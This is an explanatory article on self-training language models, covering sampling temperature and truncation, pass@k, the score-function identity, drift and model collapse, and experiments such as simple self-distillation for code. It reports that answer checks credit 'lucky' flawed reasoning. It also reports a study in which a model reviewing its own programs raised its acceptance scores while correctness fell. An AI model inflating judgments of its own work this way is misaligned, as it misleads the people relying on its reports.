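# Self-training language models on their own sampled reasoning, and weighting the samples toward correct answers

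## The self-training loop and the terms it uses

Self-training means training a model on outputs that the same model, or an earlier version of it, has produced. For language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, these outputs are usually worked solutions to problems in mathematics or programming. The model attempts many problems, each attempt is given a weight, and further training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those with the most weight. The method is appealing partly because good solutions written by people are costly and scarce, as Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues argued in *Beyond Human Data* (2023). Despite the name, self-training can involve other systems. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, a recent survey by Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), allows outside verifiers and even teacher models, and requires only that the loop run without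 continuing human annotation.

### From token probabilities to trajectories

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the model computes a score z(v), the logit, for every token v in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

π(v) = exp(z(v)/τ) / Σ exp(z(u)/τ), with the sum running over all tokens u.

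The number τ is the temperature. At τ = 1 the formula gives the model's own distribution. Lower values sharpen it and higher values flatten it. If two tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 1, they have about 0.94 and 0.06 at temperature 0.5, and 0.67 and 0.33 at temperature 2.

To produce an output, a program draws one token at random from these probabilities, appends it to the text, runs the model again on the longer text, and continues until it draws a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole output y, made of tokens y₁ to y_T, in response to a problem x is therefore a product:

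π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁).

A trajectory is a complete sampled output of this kind, including its reasoning and final answer. Its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so any single trajectory is improbable. Thirty tokens at probability 0.9 each give 0.9³⁰, or about 0.04, and real solutions are hundreds or thousands of tokens long. Practitioners therefore work with the logarithm of this probability, which turns the product into a sum.

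Most systems also truncate the distribution before drawing from it. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) traced the incoherence of text sampled from the full distribution to its tail, tens of thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely but together are drawn too often. Top-k truncation keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p or nucleus sampling, which the paper introduced, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both methods then rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one. With four tokens at 0.6, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05, a top-p threshold of 0.8 keeps the first two, rescaled to 0.71 and 0.29, and gives the other two zero probability.

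### One problem, three trajectories

Here is an example problem: *A bakery bakes 3 trays of 12 rolls. It sells 20 rolls and gives half of the rest to a food bank. How many rolls are left?* The answer is 8. Several samples from a model might include these three trajectories.

| Trajectory | Reasoning | Answer | Answer check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 3 × 12 = 36 rolls. 36 − 20 = 16 remain. Half of 16 is 8. | 8 | pass |
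| Unfinished | 3 × 12 = 36 rolls. 36 − 20 = 16 remain. | 16 | fail |
| Lucky | The bakery sold 20 rolls and a tray holds 12. 20 − 12 = 8. | 8 | pass |

An answer check is any procedure that labels a trajectory right or wrong by its final output. For the bakery problem, it compares the final number with an answer key. For a programming problem, it runs the program against unit tests, which are small cases with known results. The check does not evaluate the reasoning, so it labels the lucky trajectory right and gives the unfinished one no credit for its two correct steps.

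Lucky trajectories are common enough that researchers have classified them. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had four annotators read correct answers from a small model and sort the flaws in the reasoning into six types. Of the 131 cases they counted, 22 were numerical coincidences like the one above. Their example is simplifying 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes. Another 15 contained an error that happened not to matter, as when a model finds x = −5 instead of x = 5 and the question asks for |x|. *Miracle steps*, in which the right expression appears with no derivation, made up 21. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) gives an example in which Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct answered a competition problem correctly with no intermediate calculation. Mang and colleagues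 also tested larger models on 32 questions, chosen because the small model had only ever solved them by flawed reasoning, and found the same fault in 4 of 29 answers from GPT-5 and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. Choosing questions this way exaggerates the rate.

### Solve rate, pass@1 and pass@k

The solve rate p(x) is the probability that one sampled trajectory for problem x passes the answer check. It adds up the probabilities of all trajectories that end in the right answer, sound and lucky alike, and it depends on the temperature and truncation in use. Pass@1 is the same quantity as a score: the chance that one sample is correct, usually averaged over a set of problems. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. For a single problem, k independent samples all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

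pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If a weak model solves the bakery problem once in twenty attempts, p = 0.05. The probability that sixteen attempts all fail is 0.95¹⁶, or about 0.44, so pass@16 is about 0.56. The other three rows in the table below use the solve rates that *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reported for Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, on three programming problems.

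| Solve rate (pass@1) | pass@16 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |
| 0.17 | 0.95 | above 0.999 |
| 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.99 |
| 0.005 | 0.08 | 0.39 |

Nobody knows p exactly, and putting an estimate of it into the formula gives a pass@k that is too low on average. Chen and colleagues instead draw n samples, count the c correct ones, and compute 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of groups of k samples that contain no correct one. With 10 correct samples out of 200, their method gives a pass@16 of 0.574, compared with 0.560 from the simple formula.

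A benchmark average doesn't show how widely solve rates vary between problems. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 hand-written problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred. If every problem had a solve rate of 0.288, a hundred samples would have solved practically all of them. Many of the problems must therefore have had solve rates well under one in a hundred, and a self-training loop gets the fewest correct samples from those problems.

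### What fine-tuning does to a text's probability

Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of texts. The usual loss is the negative log-likelihood, −log π(y | x), which is the sum of −log π over the tokens of the training text. Training adjusts the model's parameters in small steps to reduce this loss, which raises the probability of the text.

At each position, one training step raises the logit of the token that occurs in the text, in proportion to 1 minus its current probability, and lowers every other token's logit in proportion to that other token's probability. The push is therefore very small for a token the model already predicts at 0.99 and strong for one at 0.05. This can be a drawback in the bakery problem. If the model gives "20 − 12" a low probability as an opening, training on the lucky trajectory pushes harder at that point than training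 on the sound trajectory pushes on its more familiar opening.

The parameters are shared across all inputs, so a step on one problem also moves the probabilities for others. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* is one of several works that use a formula from Ren and Sutherland for this spillover. In the notation of *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a step of size η on the pair (x, y) changes the log-probabilities for another prompt x′ by approximately

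−η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y).

G is the gradient of the loss at the logits, which is the push just described. K measures how much the same parameters affect the logits of both prompts, and A converts changes in logits into changes in log-probability. The formula applies directly only to the first token of an output, because later tokens depend on the text before them. Still, it shows why it can be useful to train on problems the model can already solve. When K is large, training on the bakery problem also changes the model's answers to other problems about remainders and halves, which can make them better or worse.

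### The five steps

The loop puts these pieces together.

1. **Sample.** Draw several trajectories for each problem from the current model, at a chosen temperature and truncation.
2. **Grade.** Apply an answer check, or some substitute for one, to each trajectory.
3. **Weight.** Turn the grade into a trajectory weight w, the number that multiplies the trajectory's contribution to the training update.
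4. **Train.** Adjust the parameters to increase the sum of w · log π(y | x) over the sampled trajectories.
5. **Repeat.** Sample again, this time from the newly trained model. One pass through the steps is a round.

Methods differ mostly in the third step. Unweighted self-training sets w = 1 for every trajectory, ignoring their grades. Filtering sets w = 1 for trajectories that pass and w = 0 for the rest, which keeps the sound and the lucky bakery solutions and drops the unfinished one. Other methods use fractional weights, or negative weights that lower a trajectory's probability.

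Singh and colleagues ran the filtering version on competition mathematics and programming problems. They held the sampling model fixed within each round and began each round's training from the original model to limit drift. Holding the sampler fixed takes less computation, but after the first update, the model being trained differs from the one that produced the trajectories. Trajectories are on-policy when they come from the model as it is at the moment of the update ("policy" is the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions). Standard reinforcement learning stays close to this condition by sampling new trajectories throughout training.

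### Two ancestors

The older of the two is a technique for classifiers. A researcher with a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones trains a classifier on the first group, uses it to label the second, and retrains it on both. The machine-made labels are called pseudo-labels. *Revisiting Self-Training for Neural Sequence Generation* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2019) dates the idea to a 1965 paper by Scudder. In a well-known example, *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods* (Yarowsky, 1995) separated the living and industrial senses of "plant" in 7,538 passages. Two seed words, "life" and "manufacturing", were used to label about 2% of the passages. A classifier trained on that 2% then labelled the rest, the program kept only labels above a probability threshold, and the cycle repeated. Accuracy passed 96% in tests over a set of ambiguous words.

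The threshold matters a great deal. *Self-Training*, a survey by Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022), reports that pseudo-labelling every example at once yields a classifier that performs identically to the first one. Yarowsky's program also used the fact that an English word nearly always keeps one sense throughout a document, which the seed labels did not contain. This held 99.8% of the time in his hand-tagged sample.

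Expert iteration, the second ancestor, comes from game playing. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) applies it to the board game Hex. A neural network (the apprentice) proposes moves, and a tree search (the expert) uses those proposals to explore thousands of continuations and choose a better move. The network then trains to imitate the search, which makes the next search stronger. Starting with only the rules, the system won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former tournament champion, when both ran 10,000 search iterations per move. AlphaZero, described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), used the same approach to reach superhuman play in chess, shogi and Go within 24 hours of training. Its network learned from both the search and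 the result of each game, which the rules determine. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) cites expert iteration as an inspiration for its loop on language-model reasoning, which replaces the expert with a comparison against the known answer.

### What is there to learn?

The model generates every trajectory it trains on. The data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, implies that processing a model's outputs cannot add information the model lacked. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) starts from this limit. Junxian He and colleagues faced the same puzzle when training a translation system on its own translations raised its score, although "no new information seems to be injected". They traced most of the gain to dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and some to beam search, which looks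 for high-probability translations instead of sampling them. Without either, the system scored 15.5 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, after training on its own output, compared with 15.6 before.

The theorem does not apply when an answer check supplies labels from outside the model. These labels carry little information. A pass-or-fail label carries one bit on a problem with a solve rate of 0.5, about 0.29 bits at a solve rate of 0.05, and none on a problem the model always or never solves.

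Huang and colleagues develop an explanation that doesn't depend on outside labels. Models are often better at judging whether a solution is right than at producing a right one, so a model may hold knowledge that its ordinary samples seldom express. Training on the samples it rates highest would make that knowledge easier to reach without adding any. Chen and colleagues tested selection by the model's own probabilities and by unit tests, using a version of Codex with further training. With one sample per problem, the model solved 37.7% of the benchmark. With a hundred samples per problem, choosing the one with the highest average log-probability per token raised that to 44.5%, and choosing with the unit tests raised it to 77.5%. Both kinds of selection, neither of which unweighted self-training uses, improved on a single sample, but the gain from the tests was nearly six times as large.

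## What training on unweighted samples does to a model

When every trajectory weight equals 1, training raises the log-probability of whatever the model produced. If the samples come from the model's current, unaltered distribution, the first update does not tend to make the model more confident in its most likely answers, because the pushes toward common outputs and toward rare ones cancel on average.

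### The score-function identity

The gradient ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in which a training step moves the parameters to make output y more likely. Statisticians call it the score. Its average over the model's own samples, leaving out x for brevity, is

E[∇ log π(y)] = Σ π(y) · ∇ log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇ 1 = 0.

The sums run over all possible outputs. The second equality holds because the gradient of log π is the gradient of π divided by π. The last holds because the probabilities add up to one whatever the parameters are. *Sample What You Say* (2026) gives this proof and shows more generally that if each sample has a weight f(y), the average becomes Σ f(y) · ∇π(y), which is usually not zero. Correctness weights work because they keep the terms in this sum from cancelling.

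Suppose a problem has two possible answers, and a model gives the right one with probability 0.6 and the wrong one with probability 0.4. Training on a right sample raises the right answer's logit by 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 units, and training on a wrong sample lowers it by 0.6. The average change is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0, because the smaller increases happen more often than the larger decreases. Swapping the labels "right" and "wrong" would give the same result, since the calculation doesn't depend on which answer is correct.

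The loss function also implies that, with unlimited samples, unweighted self-training would leave the model unchanged. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) describes this training as minimising the Kullback-Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one distribution is from another) between the current model's outputs and the next model's. That divergence is already at its minimum, zero, when training starts.

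### When the cancellation fails

The identity requires samples from the same distribution whose log-probability the training raises. Ordinary practice departs from this in several ways.

Changing the temperature is the clearest example of how the cancellation breaks. At temperature 0.5, the model above produces the right answer with probability 0.69 instead of 0.6, but training still updates the original distribution. The average push on the right answer's logit is therefore 0.69 − 0.60 = +0.09. If the wrong answer had been more probable, the push would have favoured it instead. Goyal and Yadav (2026), in *When Should Self-Training Be Reversed?*, prove more generally that training on samples sharpened by raising every output's probability to a power above one and rescaling moves the model toward lower Rényi entropy, a measure of how widely a distribution spreads its probability. Whether that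 helps depends on where the model started. In their simplest example, a bell curve that is too wide for the data gets closer to it, and one that is already too narrow moves further away. Truncation also breaks the cancellation, because the samples never include the tail. Some methods break the cancellation on purpose and gain accuracy from unfiltered samples.

Training for several epochs, or passes, over one batch also departs from the identity's conditions. The identity averages over fresh batches, but after the first update the parameters already depend on this batch. Suppose a model with a 0.6 probability of answering correctly samples a batch of ten that happens to contain seven right answers. The first update moves that probability slightly toward 0.7, and each further pass moves it closer.

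Training on stale samples, those drawn from an earlier version of the model, pulls the model back toward that version. If the model gave the right answer a probability of 0.6 when the samples were drawn and now gives it 0.7, the average push on that answer's logit is 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1. A single pass over a large batch split into several updates has some of this effect, because the samples are already stale after the first update. Many training runs also apply weight decay, which shrinks the parameters regardless of the samples.

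### Drift in finite samples

A single batch can still move the model even though the average change is zero. Suppose each round of training refits the two-answer model completely, so that its new probabilities equal the frequencies among N = 10 samples. The chance of drawing exactly six right answers, which would keep the probability of a right answer at 0.6, is only about 25%. Usually that probability moves to 0.5, 0.7 or further away, and the next round's samples come from the changed model.

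The new probability p̂ has mean p, so expected accuracy remains 0.6 in every round. Its variance is p(1 − p)/N. Variety, measured as 1 − Σp² (the chance that two samples give different answers), starts at 1 − 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.48. For two answers it equals 2p(1 − p), and its expected value after one round is

E[2p̂(1 − p̂)] = 2p(1 − p) · (1 − 1/N).

Each round therefore multiplies expected variety by 1 − 1/N, or 0.9 for ten samples.

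| Round | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.480 | 0.480 | 0.480 |
| 1 | 0.432 | 0.475 | 0.480 |
| 10 | 0.167 | 0.434 | 0.475 |
| 50 | 0.002 | 0.290 | 0.457 |

Once all ten samples agree, the model can never produce the other answer again. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that every such process ends with the model fixed on one answer. Since the expected accuracy must stay at 0.6, that answer is right with probability 0.6 and wrong with probability 0.4.

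Over a large set of such problems, pass@1 would not change. Pass@16 would fall from nearly 1 to 0.6, because the model would now solve 60% of the problems every time and the rest never. The loss also affects any later filtering, because a problem with a solve rate of zero yields no correct trajectories to keep.

Biologists call this process genetic drift, the random loss of gene variants in a small population. In *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026), simulated self-training matched the biologists' formula to within 0.5%, but trained networks departed from it. Small sequence-generating networks lost variety more slowly than the formula predicts, because they assigned some probability to items absent from their training data. An image-generating network concentrated on its most common outputs and lost variety faster than the formula predicts.

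With large samples, drift alone is slow. Suresh and colleagues prove that a word appearing λ times in the original data survives k rounds with probability at least 1 − exp(−λ/k). A word that appeared 100 times is almost certain to survive ten rounds and has at least a 63% chance of surviving a hundred. Drift is slower still if each round moves the probabilities only a fraction η of the way to the sample frequencies, because each round then multiplies variety by 1 − η²/N. With ten samples and η = 0.1, variety takes about 690 rounds to halve, compared with about seven under full refitting.

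Drift can also worsen a model's likelihood score without changing its average accuracy. Suppose the solve rate on two problems starts at 0.6, then falls to 0.5 on one and rises to 0.7 on the other. The average is still 0.6, but the average negative log-likelihood of the right answers rises from 0.511 to 0.525, because the logarithm changes more for the fall than for the rise. *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training* (2025) proves more generally that average behaviour stays the same, while the expected value of any convex function of that behaviour before averaging stays equal or rises. Perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, is the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token. A perplexity of 11 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 11 equally likely tokens. Perplexity should therefore respond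 to random drift before average accuracy does.

### Three rounds on OLMo-2

Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, tested the unweighted loop on OLMo-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They chose this family because its pre-training corpus is public, so they could measure perplexity on it. In each round, the current model generated one billion tokens and then continued pre-training on them. Each text began from a prefix of 0, 3 or 64 tokens from the pre-training corpus. After each of three rounds, the researchers measured this perplexity and the average score on six benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

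| Model and prefix | Average score: start | Round 1 | Round 3 | Perplexity: start | Round 1 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, none | 59.9 | 59.5 | 58.6 | 11.04 | 11.34 | 11.84 |
| 7B, 3 tokens | 59.9 | 59.2 | 58.4 | 11.04 | 11.64 | 11.99 |
| 7B, 64 tokens | 59.9 | 59.8 | 59.0 | 11.04 | 11.50 | 12.01 |
| 13B, none | 65.3 | 64.5 | 63.6 | 9.61 | 9.32 | 10.24 |
| 13B, 3 tokens | 65.3 | 64.6 | 63.1 | 9.61 | 9.64 | 10.07 |
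| 13B, 64 tokens | 65.3 | 64.0 | 63.6 | 9.61 | 9.63 | 10.12 |

The drops are small. After training on three billion tokens of its own text, no model had lost more than 2.2 points on average, and the 7B model with no prefix lost 1.3. The scores have no error bars, and a difference of a few tenths could easily be noise, but the average fell in all eighteen steps from one round to the next. The larger model lost somewhat more than the smaller one at every prefix length.

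With no prefix, the 13B model's perplexity improved from 9.61 to 9.32 in the first round, then worsened to 9.96 and 10.24. The first-round improvement is an exception to the paper's summary that perplexity stayed the same or worsened. It may not be real, because the control experiment reports a perplexity of 10.50 for the same starting model, rising to 10.60 after the same round.

Nakamura and colleagues also tried selecting texts by the model's own perplexity. The 7B model generated three times as much text as it needed and trained on only the low, middle or high third. After one round, the benchmark averages were 59.8, 59.9 and 59.5, compared with 59.5 without selection and 59.9 at the start. Training on the low third avoided most of the loss and training on the middle third avoided all of it, but none of the three produced a gain, and all three worsened perplexity on the original corpus.

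To test whether the training settings were to blame, a control run replaced the synthetic text with a billion tokens from OLMo-2's second-stage pre-training corpus. The 7B model's average rose to 60.6 and its perplexity improved from 11.43 to 11.10. The 13B model's average stayed at 65.3 and its perplexity improved from 10.50 to 10.06. The settings could therefore preserve or improve a model when the text was good. However, the second-stage corpus is a selected mixture, so this control changes the quality of the text as well as its origin.

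More of the first-stage corpus would be a closer match. The 13B model scored 65.1 after training on that, compared with 64.5 after training on synthetic text. The corresponding 7B result is hard to believe. Its average is 66.3, higher than the untouched 13B model's, its score on one reading benchmark rose 19 points, and its perplexity is identical to the other control's to three decimal places.

Loss of variety doesn't seem to explain the decline. Nakamura and colleagues measured the similarity among the generated texts and found no consistent relationship with benchmark scores. This fits the drift calculation, which predicts little loss in three rounds of a billion tokens. Text quality is a better candidate. GPT-4o compared samples that the 7B model generated without a prefix to original pre-training text, and it preferred the original in 86% of cases after the first round and 98% after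 the third. However, the experiment used general texts and did not include sampled solutions to problems.

### Changes in syntax and internal features

Gupte, Cai and colleagues came closer to the conditions of the identity in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026). They sampled at temperature 1 with no truncation, used no weight decay and made one pass over about five million tokens per round. A matched control trained on fresh real text for the same number of steps. After five rounds, perplexity on held-out real text was 2.13 times the control's for Pythia-160M, a small research model, and 1.46 times for Gemma-2-2B.

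Unbiased sampling therefore did not prevent a substantial decline. Each round still made about 300 updates on samples from the model as it was at the start of the round, and nothing steered the noise in those updates toward real text. The training settings also harmed Pythia, whose perplexity rose from 23.2 to roughly 30 even when it was trained on real text. Comparing against the control removes this part of the damage, but each lineage was trained only once.

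The same experiment used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many features, only a few of them active at a time. An autoencoder fitted to the original model described the self-trained models less and less accurately. In Gemma, the change was small in an early layer and large in a late one. Refitting the autoencoder restored most of its accuracy. In Pythia, however, information that a few features had carried was now spread over many. The information was not lost, since classifiers that used all the features performed about as well as before, but classifiers that used only the top few did worse.

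Self-training also changes the kinds of sentences a model writes. In *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language — It Restructures It* (Liu, 2026), GPT-2 generated 3,000 texts per round and trained on them, for eleven generations counting the original model. Question marks fell by 92%, passives by 56% and subjunctives by 53%. Connectives such as "however" and "moreover" more than doubled, and hedges such as "perhaps" rose by 44%. Standard complexity measures improved, with longer words, a more varied vocabulary and deeper parse trees. The model's perplexity on its own text fell from 41 to 13, so anyone monitoring only perplexity would have thought the model was steadily improving.

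Liu argues that whether a feature dies out depends more on how many nested grammatical relations it needs than on how rare it is. Across five models, this depth score explains about 29% of the variation in how features rank by speed of decline. GPT-2 trained on human text showed no such pattern, which supports a link with self-training. The evidence for the rule is weaker. The correlation was not statistically significant for GPT-2 on its own, three shorter repeat runs gave much smaller values, and question marks rose by 44% in Pythia-1.4B.

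The sampling settings also affected the result. The main runs used a temperature of 0.9, truncation and a repetition penalty. With plain sampling at temperature 1, the clause-level features still fell by 26.5% over five rounds, but the surface features fell by about 11% instead of rising. The increase in connectives and hedges therefore seems to depend on the sampling settings, while the loss of clause structure does not.

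*Silent Collapse in Recursive Learning Systems* (2026) finds that the entropy of GPT-2's predictions falls before its perplexity on validation text rises. This loss of variety may therefore be an early warning, although the OLMo-2 results suggest that it won't reveal every kind of decline.

### Collapse within a few rounds

Earlier experiments reported faster and more dramatic failures. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Shumailov and colleagues retrained a language model on its own text for ten rounds and called the resulting damage model collapse. *Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control* (2026) re-analyses their curves and describes a sharp rise in perplexity within one round, then a plateau.

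In *Collapse of Self-Trained Language Models*, Herel and Mikolov (2024) updated GPT-2 after every sequence it generated. By step 100 it was repeating variations on "the 'final' release is the 'right time'", and by step 133 it produced only repetition. By then its loss on its own output was close to zero, while its loss on real text had risen. Collapse came sooner with higher learning rates and larger models. The setup used one sequence per update and a temperature of 0.8, so each sample was very small and the sampler favoured likely tokens.

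Random number generation can also make a model collapse quickly. *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) traced this to vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. To choose a token, vLLM draws a random number for every token in the vocabulary and picks the token with the highest ratio of probability to random number. If a user sets one seed for a whole batch, every prompt gets the same random numbers at each step, which favors the same tokens in unrelated texts. Training then makes those tokens more likely. If the next round reuses the seed, the same random numbers favor tokens that are already more likely, so the effect grows.

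With a reused seed, the share of distinct four-word phrases in StableLM-2-1.6B's output fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in three rounds. With a new shared seed in each round, it ended at 0.95, and with a separate seed for every prompt, it stayed above 0.99. Each sample from the original model was statistically correct in all these runs, but the samples were not independent of one another, and the drift calculation assumes that they are.

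Separate seeds did not remove all the damage. Five of the eight models drifted slowly, with perplexity ending about 1.3 to 2 times as high. The other three became incoherent within three rounds, even though almost every phrase they produced was distinct. Liu and Han did not check how many earlier reports of rapid collapse involved a reused seed, but they did find the pattern in one published pipeline, where three quarters of the rows in the released data for one round were texts that occurred 54 to 60 times each.

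### Keeping real data in the training set

Most collapse experiments replace the training data in every round. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) argues that in practice synthetic text is added to existing human text, and finds that models do not collapse when each round's output is added to the original data. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises a later review, which likewise argues that many of the catastrophic scenarios depend on unrealistic training setups. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) distinguishes accumulating data from a second remedy, which is to add new real data in every round.

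Gilestro calculates how much new data this takes. If each round combines n samples from the model with m from an unchanging real source, variety settles at a fraction

m(2n + m − 1) / (n + 2nm + m²)

of the source's variety. When m is much smaller than n, this is close to 2m/(2m + 1), and n drops out. One real sample per round preserves about two thirds of the source's variety and ten preserve about 95%, however much synthetic data accompanies them. In the two-answer example, suppose the real source also contains the answers in proportions 0.6 and 0.4. Adding one real sample to the ten synthetic ones in each round holds expected variety at about 0.31, where it would otherwise fall to zero.

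A model can lose rare items even while its output stays varied overall. An item with frequency f appears in a batch of m real samples with probability about 1 − exp(−mf), so a round's batch needs ten thousand real samples to have even a 63% chance of including a one-in-ten-thousand item. The source of those samples must also stay free of the model's own output. In Gilestro's simulations, a lineage that adopted its own collapsed output as the new reference never recovered what it had lost.

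Even without collapse, a model can end up worse than one trained on the real data alone. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that this can happen when accumulation brings in too much synthetic text. It also describes a variant that adds only the latest model's samples to the real data, which avoids collapse if the synthetic share is small. None of these schemes pushes the model toward correct answers. In the example with one real sample per round, variety survives, but expected accuracy stays at 0.6.

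### Does improvement need outside information?

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that collapse is inherent in naive self-training, and that successful self-improvement probably comes from "human-designed, strategic synthetic pipelines that inject external intelligence". Their experiments support the first claim for the settings they tried. The second claim is an inference, because they did not test whether a successful pipeline loses its gain when its outside information is removed.

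When a model trains on fresh, unweighted samples of its own output, the average gradient is zero by the score-function identity, so a reliable gain has to come from something else. Yang and colleagues define self-improvement broadly enough to include methods that use outside help.

But an update can have a direction without outside information. Goyal and Yadav's theorem shows that sampling at a lower temperature gives it one, and this improves accuracy wherever the model's most probable answer is right. Selecting samples by the model's own probabilities also gives the update a direction. A person has to choose the temperature or the selection rule, but that choice contains no facts about any particular problem. If the choice counts as external intelligence, the claim applies to almost any training procedure.

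Outside checks do not always prevent a model from getting worse. Song and colleagues trained code models on their own programs, selecting 5,000 samples per round. They compared training with no review, with fixed checks such as whether a program compiles, and with review by the model itself. Every version they tested ended below its starting score. Fixed checks kept the programs runnable and sometimes slowed the decline. Self-review failed most clearly when the model gave each program a yes-or-no verdict, as its acceptance scores rose while the share of correct programs fell.

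If a model generates output y with probability π(y) and a check accepts it with probability r(y), the accepted samples follow a distribution proportional to π(y) · r(y). When r is the same for everything the model produces, it cancels in the rescaling, and the result is unweighted self-training. This happens when a model reviewing its own work approves all of it, or when every program passes a compile check, even if many of the programs give the wrong output.

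## How sampling temperature and truncation change what is learned

Altering the sampling settings makes training push the model in a particular direction even when nobody grades the samples, as the two-answer example in the previous section showed. The average push on the logit of any token v is q(v) − p(v), where p is the model's distribution and q is the distribution the samples come from. The push stops only when p matches q.

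### One distribution, step by step

Suppose a model is about to write the first word of a Python function's body, and only five tokens have nonzero probability. The table shows their probabilities after applying a temperature of 2, and then after top-k truncation with k = 3. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1.

| Token | Model, p | At temperature 2 | After top-3, q | Average push, q − p |
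|---|---|---|---|---|
| for | 0.500 | 0.347 | 0.443 | −0.057 |
| if | 0.250 | 0.245 | 0.314 | +0.064 |
| while | 0.150 | 0.190 | 0.243 | +0.093 |
| print | 0.060 | 0.120 | 0 | −0.060 |
| else | 0.040 | 0.098 | 0 | −0.040 |

Raising the temperature alone would more than double the probability of "else", which is a syntax error at that point. Truncation alone would raise the probabilities of the three remaining tokens by the same factor, leaving "for" twice as likely as "if". Together, they move probability from the most likely token and the tail to the second and third most likely tokens. A temperature below 1 moves probability toward the most likely token instead. At 0.5 with the same truncation, the probability of "for" would rise to 0.746.

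### Simple self-distillation

In April 2026, Zhang, Bai and colleagues at Apple tested how much a model could gain from this effect without any grading, in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*. They collected 10,168 competition programming problems and sampled one solution to each from the model they meant to improve. They discarded empty answers and one-line stubs but did not run the programs or check answers against a key. They then fine-tuned the model on these solutions with the ordinary loss. The instruct models, which answer directly, were trained for about eight passes over the data, and the thinking models, which write out long reasoning first, for about one.

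The test was LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems labeled by date. Version 6 has 131 problems in this split and version 5 has 374. Each model produced ten samples per problem.

| Model | Training temperature | v6 pass@1 | v6 pass@5 | v5 pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.8 | 12.7 → 16.2 | 23.0 → 24.0 | 12.7 → 13.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 1.6 | 34.0 → 41.5 | 41.0 → 56.8 | 34.3 → 45.7 |
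| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 1.1 | 54.5 → 57.8 | 67.5 → 71.4 | 59.6 → 63.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 1.6 | 42.4 → 55.3 | 53.5 → 71.6 | 45.8 → 54.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 1.2 | 66.1 → 68.2 | 76.7 → 80.2 | 69.1 → 69.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.2 | 69.1 → 74.4 | 86.1 → 88.0 | 67.6 → 70.7 |

The largest gain was 12.9 points for Qwen3-30B-Instruct, or about 17 of 131 problems. The same model gained 8.5 points on the larger version 5. Most of the improvement was on difficult problems. On the hard part of version 6, the model's pass@1 rose from 18.3% to 33.6% and its pass@5 from 31.1% to 54.1%. Pass@5 rose for all six models on version 6, although it fell by 1.3 points for GPT-OSS-20B on version 5. If training had only made a model repeat its most likely answers more often, pass@1 would tend to rise and pass@5 to fall.

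Better decoding settings might have produced the same gains without training, so Zhang and colleagues also varied the temperature of the original models. The original Qwen3-30B-Instruct scored between 41.3% and 43.5%, and its best setting was 11.8 points behind the trained model. The margin was 5.8 points for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, 2.2 for Qwen3-4B-Thinking and 1.1 for Qwen3-30B-Thinking, so in the last case decoding could recover about half the gain. The Llama and GPT-OSS comparisons are harder to interpret because the trained versions ran with stricter truncation than the originals, so the reported gains combine the effects of training and truncation.

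### Positions with one right token and positions with several

Zhang and colleagues explain the gains by a conflict between two kinds of position in a program, which they call locks and forks. At a lock, such as after "if n ==", there is usually one right token, but the many wrong ones together still have some probability. At a fork, such as the start of a function body, a loop, a recursive call and a new data structure may all lead to working programs. A low temperature reduces errors at locks but makes the model try the same approach every time, while a high temperature varies the approach but causes more errors at locks. Any single setting for the whole program is therefore a compromise, and training might reduce the conflict by changing the token probabilities differently at locks and forks.

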